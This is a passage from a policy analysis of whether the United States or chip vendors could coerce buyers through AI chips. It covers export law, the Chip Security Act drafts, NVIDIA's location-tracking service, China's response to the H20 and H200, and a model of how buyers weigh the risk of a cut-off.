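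These reports are evidence of what people believe, and sometimes of what a supplier could do, but not of what it would do. They still matter for chips because a government can reject a product because of a fear that later turns out to be wrong.

### An aircraft without a kill switch

Buyers of the American F-35 fighter can depend on the United States even if the aircraft has no hidden switch. After the United States paused its support for Ukraine in March 2025, politicians in several European countries that had ordered the F-35 asked whether Washington could disable it remotely. The Pentagon office that runs the programme said the aircraft had no kill switch, Belgium's chief of defence said it was not remote-controlled, and no public evidence contradicts them.

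But an F-35 needs a steady supply of things that its owner doesn't control:

- Mission data files tell the aircraft's sensors how to recognize particular radars and missiles. American laboratories produce or help to produce them for most foreign users. An old file keeps working, but it becomes less reliable as opponents change their equipment.
- The maintenance software, which the United States manages, tracks the condition of each aircraft and the parts it needs.
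- Spare parts come largely from a shared international pool, so an air force may hold only a small stock of its own.
- Upgrades to the aircraft's own software come from its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin.

If the United States stopped all four, every working aircraft could still take off on the first day. Within weeks, some would be waiting for parts, and mechanics would take others apart to keep the rest flying. A year later, the air force might still have some usable aircraft, but they would be less able to survive against a modern enemy. Israel would be better placed than most because it negotiated the right to fit its own electronics and do more of its own maintenance.

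The decline would be gradual, like the effect of an export ban on a country's stock of chips, and the owner would have time to ration what it had and look for substitutes. Much like the F-35, an ordinary AI chip keeps running without new firmware but misses fixes for bugs and security flaws. A chip with an expiry date, however, would stop working on that date no matter how carefully its owner maintained it.

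A denial that a product contains a kill switch can therefore be accurate and still not tell buyers how long the product would remain useful without further support from the supplier, which is what they most need to know.

### Vendor decisions and state orders

One test of whether a cutoff was the supplier's decision or a state's is whether the supplier would have continued if no government had acted. Microsoft would presumably have kept serving Khan and Nayara. It stopped serving the Israeli unit on its own initiative, after press reports and, judging by Smith's message, some concern among its staff. Nayara's case falls between the two, because the EU acted against Nayara but did not clearly require Microsoft to suspend its services in India.

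Who can remedy a cutoff depends on whether the vendor chose it or the law required it. A customer in Nayara's position can take the vendor to court, because the vendor had a choice. Khan's dispute was with the US government, since no contract can oblige an American company to break American law. Microsoft's promise to litigate for its government customers could delay or defeat an order that went beyond the president's powers, but it would do nothing against a lawful one.

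Vendors also have more to lose from a cutoff than governments do. Milward told the committee that a company that willingly cut off its customers would not stay in business for long. A government loses some tax revenue and goodwill, but it doesn't depend on the sales, and it may care much more about the concession it is demanding than about those losses. A vendor's good record with customers is therefore a poor guide to what its home state might order.

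Only the American measures against Ukraine and the ICC fit weaponized interdependence reasonably well, because in both cases the United States used its control over something others relied on to press a demand. For the ICC, losing technology has so far been mostly a threat. The EU wanted to reduce Russia's oil income, and nothing suggests that it meant to cut off an Indian refiner's email. The Israeli case involved no state coercion.

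If chips need renewals, the keyholder would stop signing them whether the cause was a state order, a lawyer's caution or a breach of the vendor's terms. The owner might not know at first which was the cause, and in a crisis it might mistake a vendor's caution for an attack.

A state might not need a law about chips to block their licence renewals. If signing a renewal counted as providing a service, a general sanctions order against a foreign company could oblige an American keyholder to stop signing for it, even if the officials who wrote the order had never thought about chips. The company's chips would then stop working when their current licences expired, unless the government noticed the problem and issued an exemption in time.

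## Who could exercise this power over AI chips today

The United States comes closer to having this power than any other state, because most of the leading AI chip designers are American companies and American export law still applies to their chips abroad. As of December 2026, it can stop many new chips from reaching other countries, and it is gaining the ability to see where chips already sold are running. Nobody has publicly shown that a government or a vendor can switch off those chips remotely.

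### NVIDIA and the other suppliers

NVIDIA is the most obvious candidate for a hub. It sells the most widely used AI chips and has update authority over them, because they run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. But the chips keep working without updates, so an owner who distrusts a new version can stay on the old one.

As a seller, NVIDIA is more like the owner of the only mine than like SWIFT, because data centres don't need its help to reach one another. It is closer to a broker in attestation, where a company that rents a GPU can use NVIDIA's service to check whether the chip is genuine and runs approved firmware. If the service stopped responding, the customer would have to check the chip's report another way or trust the cloud provider. Most work on AI chips doesn't depend on such checks.

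The programming tools come closest to having a real network effect. Developers have written much of the world's AI software for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, and each new program makes NVIDIA's chips more useful to other buyers. This helps NVIDIA keep customers, but it gives the company no way to cut off a customer that already has the chips and the software.

Buyers have suppliers other than NVIDIA. AMD and Intel sell AI chips, Google and Amazon design their own, and Huawei is the best-known Chinese maker. But a country that replaced its NVIDIA chips with AMD's would still be exposed to pressure from Washington, even though it no longer depended on NVIDIA's signing key. American export rules classify chips mainly by capability, whatever the brand, so they cover all the American designers. The hub, if there is one, is the American government's jurisdiction over these companies. To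 use updates against a country that owned several brands, Washington would need each vendor's cooperation, because AMD's chips do not accept updates signed with NVIDIA's key.

China would have similar jurisdiction over Huawei, but it could put little pressure on a country that owned few Huawei chips.

NVIDIA also has limited knowledge of where its chips end up. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on December 3 that "the supply chain is very complicated", according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). NVIDIA sells chips to computer makers, which combine them with other companies' parts to build servers and then sell the servers. A vendor that wanted to refuse updates to one country would first have to find out which of its chips were there.

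### How export law follows a chip

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department control exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A company in Jakarta may therefore need a US licence to sell an NVIDIA server to a buyer in the same city. Commerce also claims authority over some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, under its "foreign direct product" rules. These rules are relevant to NVIDIA because it has most of its chips made in Taiwan.

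Commerce has a well-established power to stop future supply and can use it quickly. In August 2022 it told NVIDIA by letter that sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China now needed a licence, with immediate effect. In April 2018 it barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment that had broken the terms of an earlier settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. Less than a month later, ZTE announced that it had stopped its main operations. In June it agreed to pay $1 billion, replace its leadership and accept outside compliance monitors, and Commerce lifted the ban the following month. The ban put pressure on a company rather than a government, as in the dollar-clearing cases.

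The US government needed European help or a threat of sanctions to influence SWIFT, which was subject to European law. It can give orders directly to NVIDIA, which has its headquarters in California. Foreign buyers would also find it hard to fight such an order in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of the Commerce Department's export decisions from the usual rules for challenging a federal agency, so a buyer could not count on a quick hearing like the one Nayara got in Delhi.

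#### Ordering a vendor to withhold an update

US export law covers software as well as hardware, and the US government has already used it in a way that threatened updates to devices abroad. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so American suppliers needed a licence to send it most goods and software. Owners of Huawei phones risked losing updates from Google. Within days, the department issued a temporary licence that let suppliers support phones already on the market, and it renewed the licence several times before letting it lapse in August 2020. The phones kept working after that because they didn't need renewed authorisation to run.

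Some export penalties cover support more directly. When Commerce issues a denial order against a company, the standard terms forbid others to service American goods the company owns, including by maintaining or modifying them. Another rule forbids anyone to service an item they know was exported illegally. If NVIDIA learned that a server had been smuggled, this rule might already require it to refuse support.

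It is less clear how these rules would apply to chips that needed a regularly renewed licence to operate. The regulations generally exclude software that anyone may download freely, and vendors publish many of their updates. Such a licence might be only a short signed number, which may not count as software or as a service. No court appears to have decided the question for an AI chip, since no vendor has sold one that works this way. If such chips existed, Commerce would probably write a new rule for them.

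#### Ordering a vendor to issue an update

It would be harder to make a vendor write and sign an update that restricted its customers' chips. The 2018 act mainly lets the government forbid exports or permit them with conditions, and it contains no obvious power to order a company to produce new software. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for many American sanctions, lets a president who has declared an emergency "direct and compel" certain dealings in foreign-owned property. It is uncertain whether a president could use that wording to force engineers to write code.

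The closest precedent comes from a criminal investigation. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The phone accepted only software that Apple had signed, so the FBI wanted Apple to write and sign a version that would allow unlimited guesses at the passcode. Apple refused, arguing in part that the order would compel it to speak against its will. The government dropped the case in March after finding another way into the phone. By then another magistrate judge had rejected a similar request in New York, but no appeals court ruled on the issue.

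The FBI also had the iPhone in its possession. Even if Washington won a case against NVIDIA and obtained a signed file, foreign owners could decline to install it. Requiring a control mechanism before a chip can be exported would be more practical. Congress has been considering a law of this kind, though so far mainly for tracking chips.

### Versions of the Chip Security Act

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a physicist, originally wanted chips to stop working in countries without the necessary authorization, which went beyond tracking them, according to ActuIA's *Foster Bill*. He acknowledged that this would be technically difficult but wanted to start discussing it with chip designers.

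The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on May 8, would first give the Commerce Department 180 days to require a way of verifying the location of every advanced AI chip before export. Eight House members from both parties introduced their own version a week later, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

The Senate bill would also require Commerce to study what else to build into exported chips. The study would have to cover methods of checking what work a chip is doing and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. For each method, it would have to estimate the cost, any loss of performance and the risk of creating new security flaws. Commerce could then require the mechanisms it considered appropriate, without another vote in Congress.

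The purposes for which Commerce could choose a mechanism include "any national security or foreign policy objective" that the commerce secretary considers appropriate. The phrase "illicitly acquired" limits one item in the study, not these purposes. A mechanism that can slow a smuggled chip can probably slow a lawfully bought one too, and a trade dispute could easily involve a foreign policy objective. The bill would therefore allow an official to require something close to a tool of coercion, though it doesn't order anyone to build one.

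A discussion draft from August 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), is milder. Representative Bill Huizenga's draft was still unfinished, with question marks in place of one deadline. It differs from the Senate bill on several points that matter for coercion:

| Provision | Senate bill, May 2025 | House draft, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring location checks | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
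| Accepted forms of location check | Left to Commerce | Audits, company certifications, signals to a trusted server, or other reliable methods |
| Deadline for studying further mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
| Study must cover modifying chips' functionality | Yes, for illicitly acquired chips | No |
| Any foreign policy objective allowed | Yes | Yes |
| Results can become mandatory without a new law | Yes, within 2 years of the study | Yes, within 2 years of the study |
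| Kill switches | No mention | Not required |

The House draft wouldn't require Commerce to impose a kill switch, but it wouldn't forbid Commerce to do so either. Under the draft, nothing in the law may be read as requiring Commerce to demand a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the law, claims that the law "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the wording it quotes is also about what the law requires.

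Both versions would let Commerce record the location and user of each exported chip and require exporters to supply this information. The government could use the record to track foreign computing power, even if Commerce never required anything beyond location checks.

The House draft also addresses the risk that restrictions could drive buyers to foreign chips. Commerce would have to assess how competitive those chips were, and could try to extend American rules to them. If it tried this and still found that foreign chips were undermining the law, it could waive the requirements on American chips.

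The semiconductor industry opposed the law. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). As of November, the version under discussion would accept facility inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips. This version is closer to the House draft than to the original Senate bill.

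#### Standing in the defence bill

The Chip Security Act had not become law by December 5, 2026, but it was close to being added to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, a package of changes to the Senate's version included it and two other chip bills, according to a news report reproduced in *Tech* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. One of these, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress a say in chip exports to China and other "countries of concern", and ban sales of the most advanced chips to them for 18 months. The other, the MATCH Act, would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced versions of all three.

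On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his approval was the last the bills needed to join the defence package. The package was due for release within days. Its final wording matters because a law limited to location checks would give Washington much less power than one that kept the Senate's study of ways to modify chips.

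### NVIDIA's monitoring service

While Congress debated chip tracking, NVIDIA began to do some of it voluntarily. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a free service that lets customers see the condition of their GPUs across several data centres. NVIDIA confirmed to Reuters that the data could also indicate which country a chip was in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). NVIDIA would not say whether the service could prevent smuggling.

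On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out computing power for AI) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It now described the service as a tool for verifying the location and identity of its products for export compliance (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). NVIDIA also said it would continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery and would set up a team to test the national security risks of its products, services and customers.

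The requirement covers neoclouds in allied countries as well as those in places known for smuggling. American neoclouds are exempt, so a British company would have to report on its chips when an American competitor might not. The service still monitors only a small share of the millions of GPUs NVIDIA has sold, but the requirement should increase the number.

Fleet Intelligence is better at revealing that chips are missing than at finding them. Suppose a neocloud in Thailand buys 10,000 GPUs and only 9,000 report from Thailand. NVIDIA would have a reason to send an inspector, although the other 1,000 might be in storage. If they had gone to China, their new owner could keep them from reporting.

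The service includes no known penalty for customers that refuse to use it, but NVIDIA could refuse to sell them more chips. That seems to be enough to persuade some companies to use it. Richard Rudometkin, a vice-president of International Computer Concepts, an American company with operations in Malaysia, told Martin that if promising to use the tool would help win approval for GPUs, "then, by all means, we're going to do it".

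Foster believes NVIDIA could do more. He told MIT Technology Review in November that when he discussed technical safeguards with the company's representatives, they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". They "never put anything in writing", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), and NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Foster cosponsors the Chip Security Act, so he has an interest in presenting it as feasible.

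Other evidence supports him, though. Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations, that Google already tracks the location of the AI chips in its own data centres. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) points out that engineers have demonstrated location checks based on signal delay on NVIDIA's H100. Less than three weeks after Foster's interview, NVIDIA itself presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to verify location. All of this evidence concerns finding chips, which is much easier than disabling them against their owner's will.

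### The remote-access rule

Chinese companies may be able to rent chips in another country instead of smuggling them. A Commerce rule in force since November 19, 2026, is meant to close this route. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Martin reports that companies also need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher than normal risk of diversion.

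The rule extends American influence beyond who may buy chips to whom those buyers may serve. A Malaysian data centre operator that wants more chips now has to consider whether Washington would approve of its customers. Secondary sanctions work in much the same way. Thailand is an American treaty ally and Singapore a close security partner, so the rule shows that Washington will restrict friendly countries when its target is China.

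Rudometkin's company has already had to put Malaysian customers through additional compliance checks, even though they had passed its earlier ones. He supports safeguards against smugglers but worries about "vilifying an entire region".

The rule's legal basis may be open to challenge. Export law was written for goods, software and technical knowledge that move between places, and renting out a computer over the internet doesn't move it. NVIDIA promised to follow the rule but urged Congress to pass a law authorizing it. The company may just want a stable policy, but its request suggests that a new statute would give the rule a stronger legal basis. A rule that let Commerce decide on chip renewals would raise similar doubts.

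### Political pressure on NVIDIA

Jensen Huang's testimony on December 3 showed how exposed NVIDIA is to the US government. He testified after news of an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities are investigating for smuggling GPUs into China. US officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence, but he said he did not believe she had any. NVIDIA's board had reportedly forced him to resign in November and reinstated him 11 days later.

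NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He maintained that NVIDIA had complied with export controls. His prepared statement denied that the company had knowingly sold advanced chips to anyone who diverted them to China (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

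Senators of both parties wanted tighter control. Scott asked whether companies could be trusted with America's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Huang put national security at risk. President Trump was more protective of Huang, writing during the hearing that he should be allowed to continue his work if the investigation found nothing important.

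A company in this position has strong reasons to go along with an informal request, so the US government might be able to influence NVIDIA's decisions about foreign customers without first settling all the legal questions. But the hearing was about keeping chips away from China, so it is weak evidence that Congress would support cutting off an ally over a trade dispute, especially as the Senate bill also refers to fostering goodwill by supplying allies with computing power.

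### What Washington could do to a buyer now

If the United States wanted to force a concession from Malaysia this month, it could refuse licences for new chips almost at once. If Malaysia's stock were like the one in the earlier example, the country would lose about 6% of its chips in three months and 25% in a year. Malaysian companies planning to expand would feel the refusal sooner, because they would not get the chips they had expected to add.

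The US government could also learn a good deal about Malaysia's existing chips. It has licence applications and NVIDIA's sales records, and could ask for whatever NVIDIA learns from site inspections and Fleet Intelligence. This would be an early and incomplete version of the panopticon effect, because it would reveal much less about the chips of companies with something to hide than about those of companies that cooperate.

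An order to stop updates and technical support would probably be lawful if Commerce drafted it carefully, but it would work slowly, because Malaysia's chips would keep running on their current firmware.

The US government does not appear to have a way to disable the chips themselves. NVIDIA denied in August 2025 that its chips contain kill switches. The smuggling is better evidence than the denial, because chips running in China in violation of US law would be the most natural targets for remote disablement, and the senators who complained about them did not ask why nobody had switched them off. The chips might still be running because the government is saving a secret mechanism for a war, but it could not use that mechanism for coercion while keeping it secret. The government might also not know which chips to target.

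The Chip Security Act could change this, though not soon. If the original Senate version became law this month and Commerce used all the time allowed, a mechanism that could modify chips might not become mandatory until the end of 2029. Under the House draft, the date could be as late as the end of 2030. Either requirement would apply to chips not yet exported, so it would not cover Malaysia's existing chips unless someone moved them across a border or sold them to a new owner.

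## Whether importers would still buy the chips

An approver has leverage only over countries that buy chips needing its approval, so a government that feared a cut-off could refuse to buy them. Buyers would know before paying that the approval had to be renewed, whereas SWIFT's early members could hardly have foreseen that access to the network would be used for coercion.

The buyer would face the hold-up problem, the risk that a partner demands better terms once the buyer has made an investment that depends on that partner. Suppose a company plans a power station beside a coal mine. It can bargain with several mines before it builds, but afterwards the mine next door can raise its price by nearly the cost of transporting coal from elsewhere. A company that expects this may insist on a long contract, build a smaller station or not build at all. Computer makers have had the same worry about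 chips. When IBM chose Intel's processors for its personal computer in the early 1980s, it wanted a second supplier, so Intel let AMD make them too.

### The buyer's calculation

As an illustration, suppose a governed chip that runs without interruption is worth 100 to its buyer, net of its price. If the chip were cut off, the buyer would lose that 100 and another 50 in wasted spending and disruption, for a total loss of 150. The best alternative that no one abroad can switch off is worth 60.

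If the chance of a cut-off is *p*, the governed chip is worth 100 − 150*p* on average. That is more than 60 when *p* is below 40/150, so the buyer accepts a risk of up to about 27%.

If a new manufacturer offers an ungoverned chip worth 95, the buyer's limit falls to 5/150, or about 3%, even though the buyer trusts the approver as much as before. Whether buyers are deterred therefore depends on substitutes as much as on trust. Spread evenly over a four-year working life, the two limits are about 7.5% and 0.8% a year. Many governments would hesitate to put the chance of a serious quarrel with a great power below 0.8% a year.

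With a baseline ruleset, buyers would accept a higher risk of a cut-off, because a cut-off would do less harm. The table shows the highest risk the buyer would accept.

| Value of the best alternative | Cut-off costs 150 | Baseline halves the cost to 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 27% | 53% |
| 80 | 13% | 27% |
| 95 | 3% | 7% |

A small reserve of ungoverned chips has a similar effect. If the buyer runs its hospitals and other essential services on the reserve, a cut-off might no longer cause the extra 50 in losses, which would raise the buyer's limit for the remaining chips from 27% to 40%. The reserve makes the buyer more willing to use governed chips for everything else, but it leaves the approver with less to threaten. Cautious governments would probably hedge like this more often than they would refuse governed chips outright, much as China built CIPS while still using SWIFT.

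Deterrence might also appear first in prices. If the alternative is worth 95 to a buyer, and the governed chip is worth 85 because the buyer sees a 10% risk of a cut-off, the vendor could still make the sale by lowering the price by a little more than 10.

A buyer can lose from a hold-up even if its chips never stop working. Before the purchase, access to governed chips is worth at most 40 more to the buyer than the alternative. Once the buyer depends on the chips, it might concede almost 150 to keep them running, and the approver could demand concessions again at the next renewal. A careful buyer would count these possible concessions among the risks of buying.

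A company would count only the business it would lose in a cut-off, while its government would also have to consider everyone who relies on the company and any concessions the government itself might have to make. If the company would lose 150 and the country 400, the company would accept a cut-off risk of up to 27%, but the government would accept only up to 10%. At a risk of 20%, the company would want to buy chips that its government wanted to keep out.

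### China and the H20

China's dispute with NVIDIA over the H20 chip is the closest thing to a test of how a rival would react to a suspected kill switch. NVIDIA had weakened the H20 to comply with American export limits, but the Trump administration still blocked its sale to China in April 2025, then lifted the block in July. On July 15, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said on television that the idea was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reported that some senior Chinese leaders found this insulting.

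Notebookcheck reports that within a week, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to stop placing new H20 orders on security grounds. On July 31 it publicly summoned NVIDIA to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and hand over documents. According to Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly revealed that NVIDIA had mature technology for tracking its chips and disabling them remotely. The regulator also pointed out that American lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips (TRT World, 2025). The Chip Security Act was then less than three months old and had not moved in Congress, but it had already given a foreign regulator an argument against American chips.

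NVIDIA immediately denied that its chips had backdoors giving anyone remote access or control. In August it published a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, directed at Washington as well as Beijing. NVIDIA argued that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would damage trust in American technology. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

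NVIDIA's main historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted phone calls, but the government held copies of the keys so that investigators could listen in. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could get around this feature. Few private customers wanted the chip, and the government gave up on it within a few years. The example supports NVIDIA's point that buyers avoid products with a known government backdoor. But unlike most buyers of AI chips, Clipper's customers were in the position of a buyer whose alternative is worth 95, because they could easily buy or download other encryption.

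NVIDIA was also defending its own sales, and its denial could not remove all doubt, because customers cannot easily prove that a complex chip has no hidden mechanism. The company distinguished a built-in kill switch from optional monitoring software that the user controls. In November 2026 it decided to require foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, which fits this distinction less well because the software is no longer optional for them.

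#### What Chinese companies bought

On August 12, 2025, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* reported that Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging a range of firms from using the H20. The guidance was strongest for work connected to government or national security. China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, also asked firms to stop buying any NVIDIA chips.

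Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes that NVIDIA sold no H20s in China in its quarter to late July. The American ban covered most of that quarter, which ended before the summons, so the figure is little use for judging the guidance. The following quarter is more informative. The United States was by then allowing sales, but NVIDIA sold only about $50 million worth of H20s and said that large orders had not come.

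After a summit with Xi Jinping in late 2025, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. Washington eventually approved ten companies, but this time Beijing was the main obstacle. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

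By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to two unnamed sources in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000. On November 17 NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to October 25 but was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If the $2.4 billion covered all 600,000 chips, each would have sold for $4,000, far below any plausible price. Either the stockpile is smaller than the sources believed or NVIDIA recorded most of those sales elsewhere or at another time.

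The companies themselves were eager to buy. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China wanted more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Buyers who pay that much evidently don't expect anyone to switch the chips off soon. Servers with NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy, cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered over three million of a less powerful NVIDIA graphics card, at a total list price of more than $35 billion (BNN Bloomberg, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, 2026). NVIDIA might fill only 5% to 10% of those orders (Stan, *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, 2026).

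#### Security fears and industrial policy

When Beijing restricted NVIDIA's chips, it might have feared surveillance or a shutdown, but it also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. An August 2025 Nikkei Asia article, listed by the Hoover Institution, reported that Chinese cities were aiming for 70% self-sufficiency in AI chips.

The stricter guidance for government and security work fits a concern about backdoors, which would do the most harm there. But the timing suggests the regulator's concerns were partly a response to Lutnick's remarks. The planning agency's request to stop buying all NVIDIA chips, whatever their features, looks more like industrial policy.

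Later rules are harder to interpret. In July 2026 The Information reported that officials were willing to let companies buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, but wanted them to prioritize Chinese chips for inference (running finished models). Chinese chips are more competitive at inference, so the rule would reserve a market for Huawei and its domestic rivals. It would also make sense as a precaution, because a shutdown would immediately interrupt everyday services running on American chips, while a company could resume an interrupted training run later on other hardware.

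The approvals are the best evidence of how Beijing judged the risk. A government convinced that Washington could disable H200s would have been reckless to let its leading AI companies install tens of thousands of them. Beijing probably thought the risk was real but small, and cared more about building up its own chip industry. It gave up a lot of computing power to do so. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

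Governed chips might have only a modest effect on sales to China, because China is already limiting its purchases for other reasons. But an openly declared foreign key would considerably strengthen the security argument against buying a chip. Regulators would no longer need to rely on unnamed experts, and companies would find it harder to argue for exceptions. China would probably refuse such chips for anything important unless it held one of the keys.

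### How good the Chinese alternative is

Huawei is still far behind NVIDIA. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with NVIDIA's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its total output will have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of NVIDIA's total of about 23 million.

Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data quickly. The company has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. If it had only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind NVIDIA's until at least 2030.

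Buyers care about what they get for their money, though, and that gap depends on what they use the chips for. If Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it performs less than a third as many operations per dollar as NVIDIA's B300. But the two chips move about the same amount of data to and from memory per dollar, and running large models often depends more on memory than on calculation. In the example's terms, the Chinese chip might be worth 60 or less for training and considerably more for running models. However, Huawei can't make many 950DTs yet. They account for only about 320,000 of the 1.5 million chips, and Huawei's more common version uses slower memory.

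Poor software reduces the value of Chinese chips for both kinds of work. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI described the Chinese programming tools as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expected Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training whenever they could get them.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) estimates the computing power of one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye worked out the site's power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales to judge which chips it probably contained. The site has about as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

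Chinese companies other than Huawei are also building large systems. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, says that a cluster of 100,000 domestic AI processors from the computer maker Sugon could meet 5% to 10% of China's demand for running language models. Such systems help China do without American chips, but they don't give other countries an alternative. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips around the world because it can't meet demand at home.

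For most importers, then, the Chinese alternative is currently of little use, because they can't buy it in quantity. This could change before governed chips are common, because Epoch AI expects Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory to grow quickly. NVIDIA had about 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026, but Epoch AI expects it to have 11 times as much in 2028. Importers would then have to consider whether Huawei's chips were any safer, since Huawei answers to the Chinese government.

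### Allies

European governments have moved away from American services that have good substitutes, but they keep buying American AI chips. France announced in January 2026 that its civil servants would replace Microsoft Teams and Zoom with a French program, Visio, by 2027. That month, the European Parliament called on the EU to depend less on foreign technology.

Chips have proved much harder to replace. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. No European company makes suitable chips on that scale. JUPITER, a German supercomputer that was Europe's fastest when it opened in September 2025, runs on about 24,000 NVIDIA chips. In an August 2025 trade framework with the United States, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

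Under the framework, the EU also planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern", and in return the United States would try to make chip exports easier. European governments were therefore already willing to accept some American conditions on chips while they talked about sovereignty.

In October 2025 the European Commission published a framework for rating cloud services on their independence from foreign control, with the origin of their hardware and software among the criteria. The highest rating requires a service to have no critical dependence on anyone outside the EU. A data centre that uses NVIDIA chips would be very unlikely to qualify, and one whose chips also needed renewals from the United States would fall even further short.

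Drezner's earlier book, *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), helps explain why allies might be both willing customers and attractive targets. Drezner argued that governments impose sanctions most readily on adversaries but get larger concessions from allies. An adversary expects more conflicts and fears that anything it gives up now will weaken it in the next one. An ally has less reason to worry about this, so it may prefer a concession to a long dispute. Drezner tested the argument with a statistical analysis of past sanctions and with case studies, including American pressure on both Koreas over their nuclear programmes. In the 1970s, South Korea gave up a plan to buy a plant that could have produced plutonium, while North Korea was much harder to coerce in the 1990s.

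If he is right, renewals would give Washington more useful leverage over Germany or Japan than over China. Allies would also probably buy the chips, because they would think a complete cut-off unlikely and could usually end a dispute by conceding something. They would experience the hold-up problem more as a series of small concessions than as a sudden loss of computing power.

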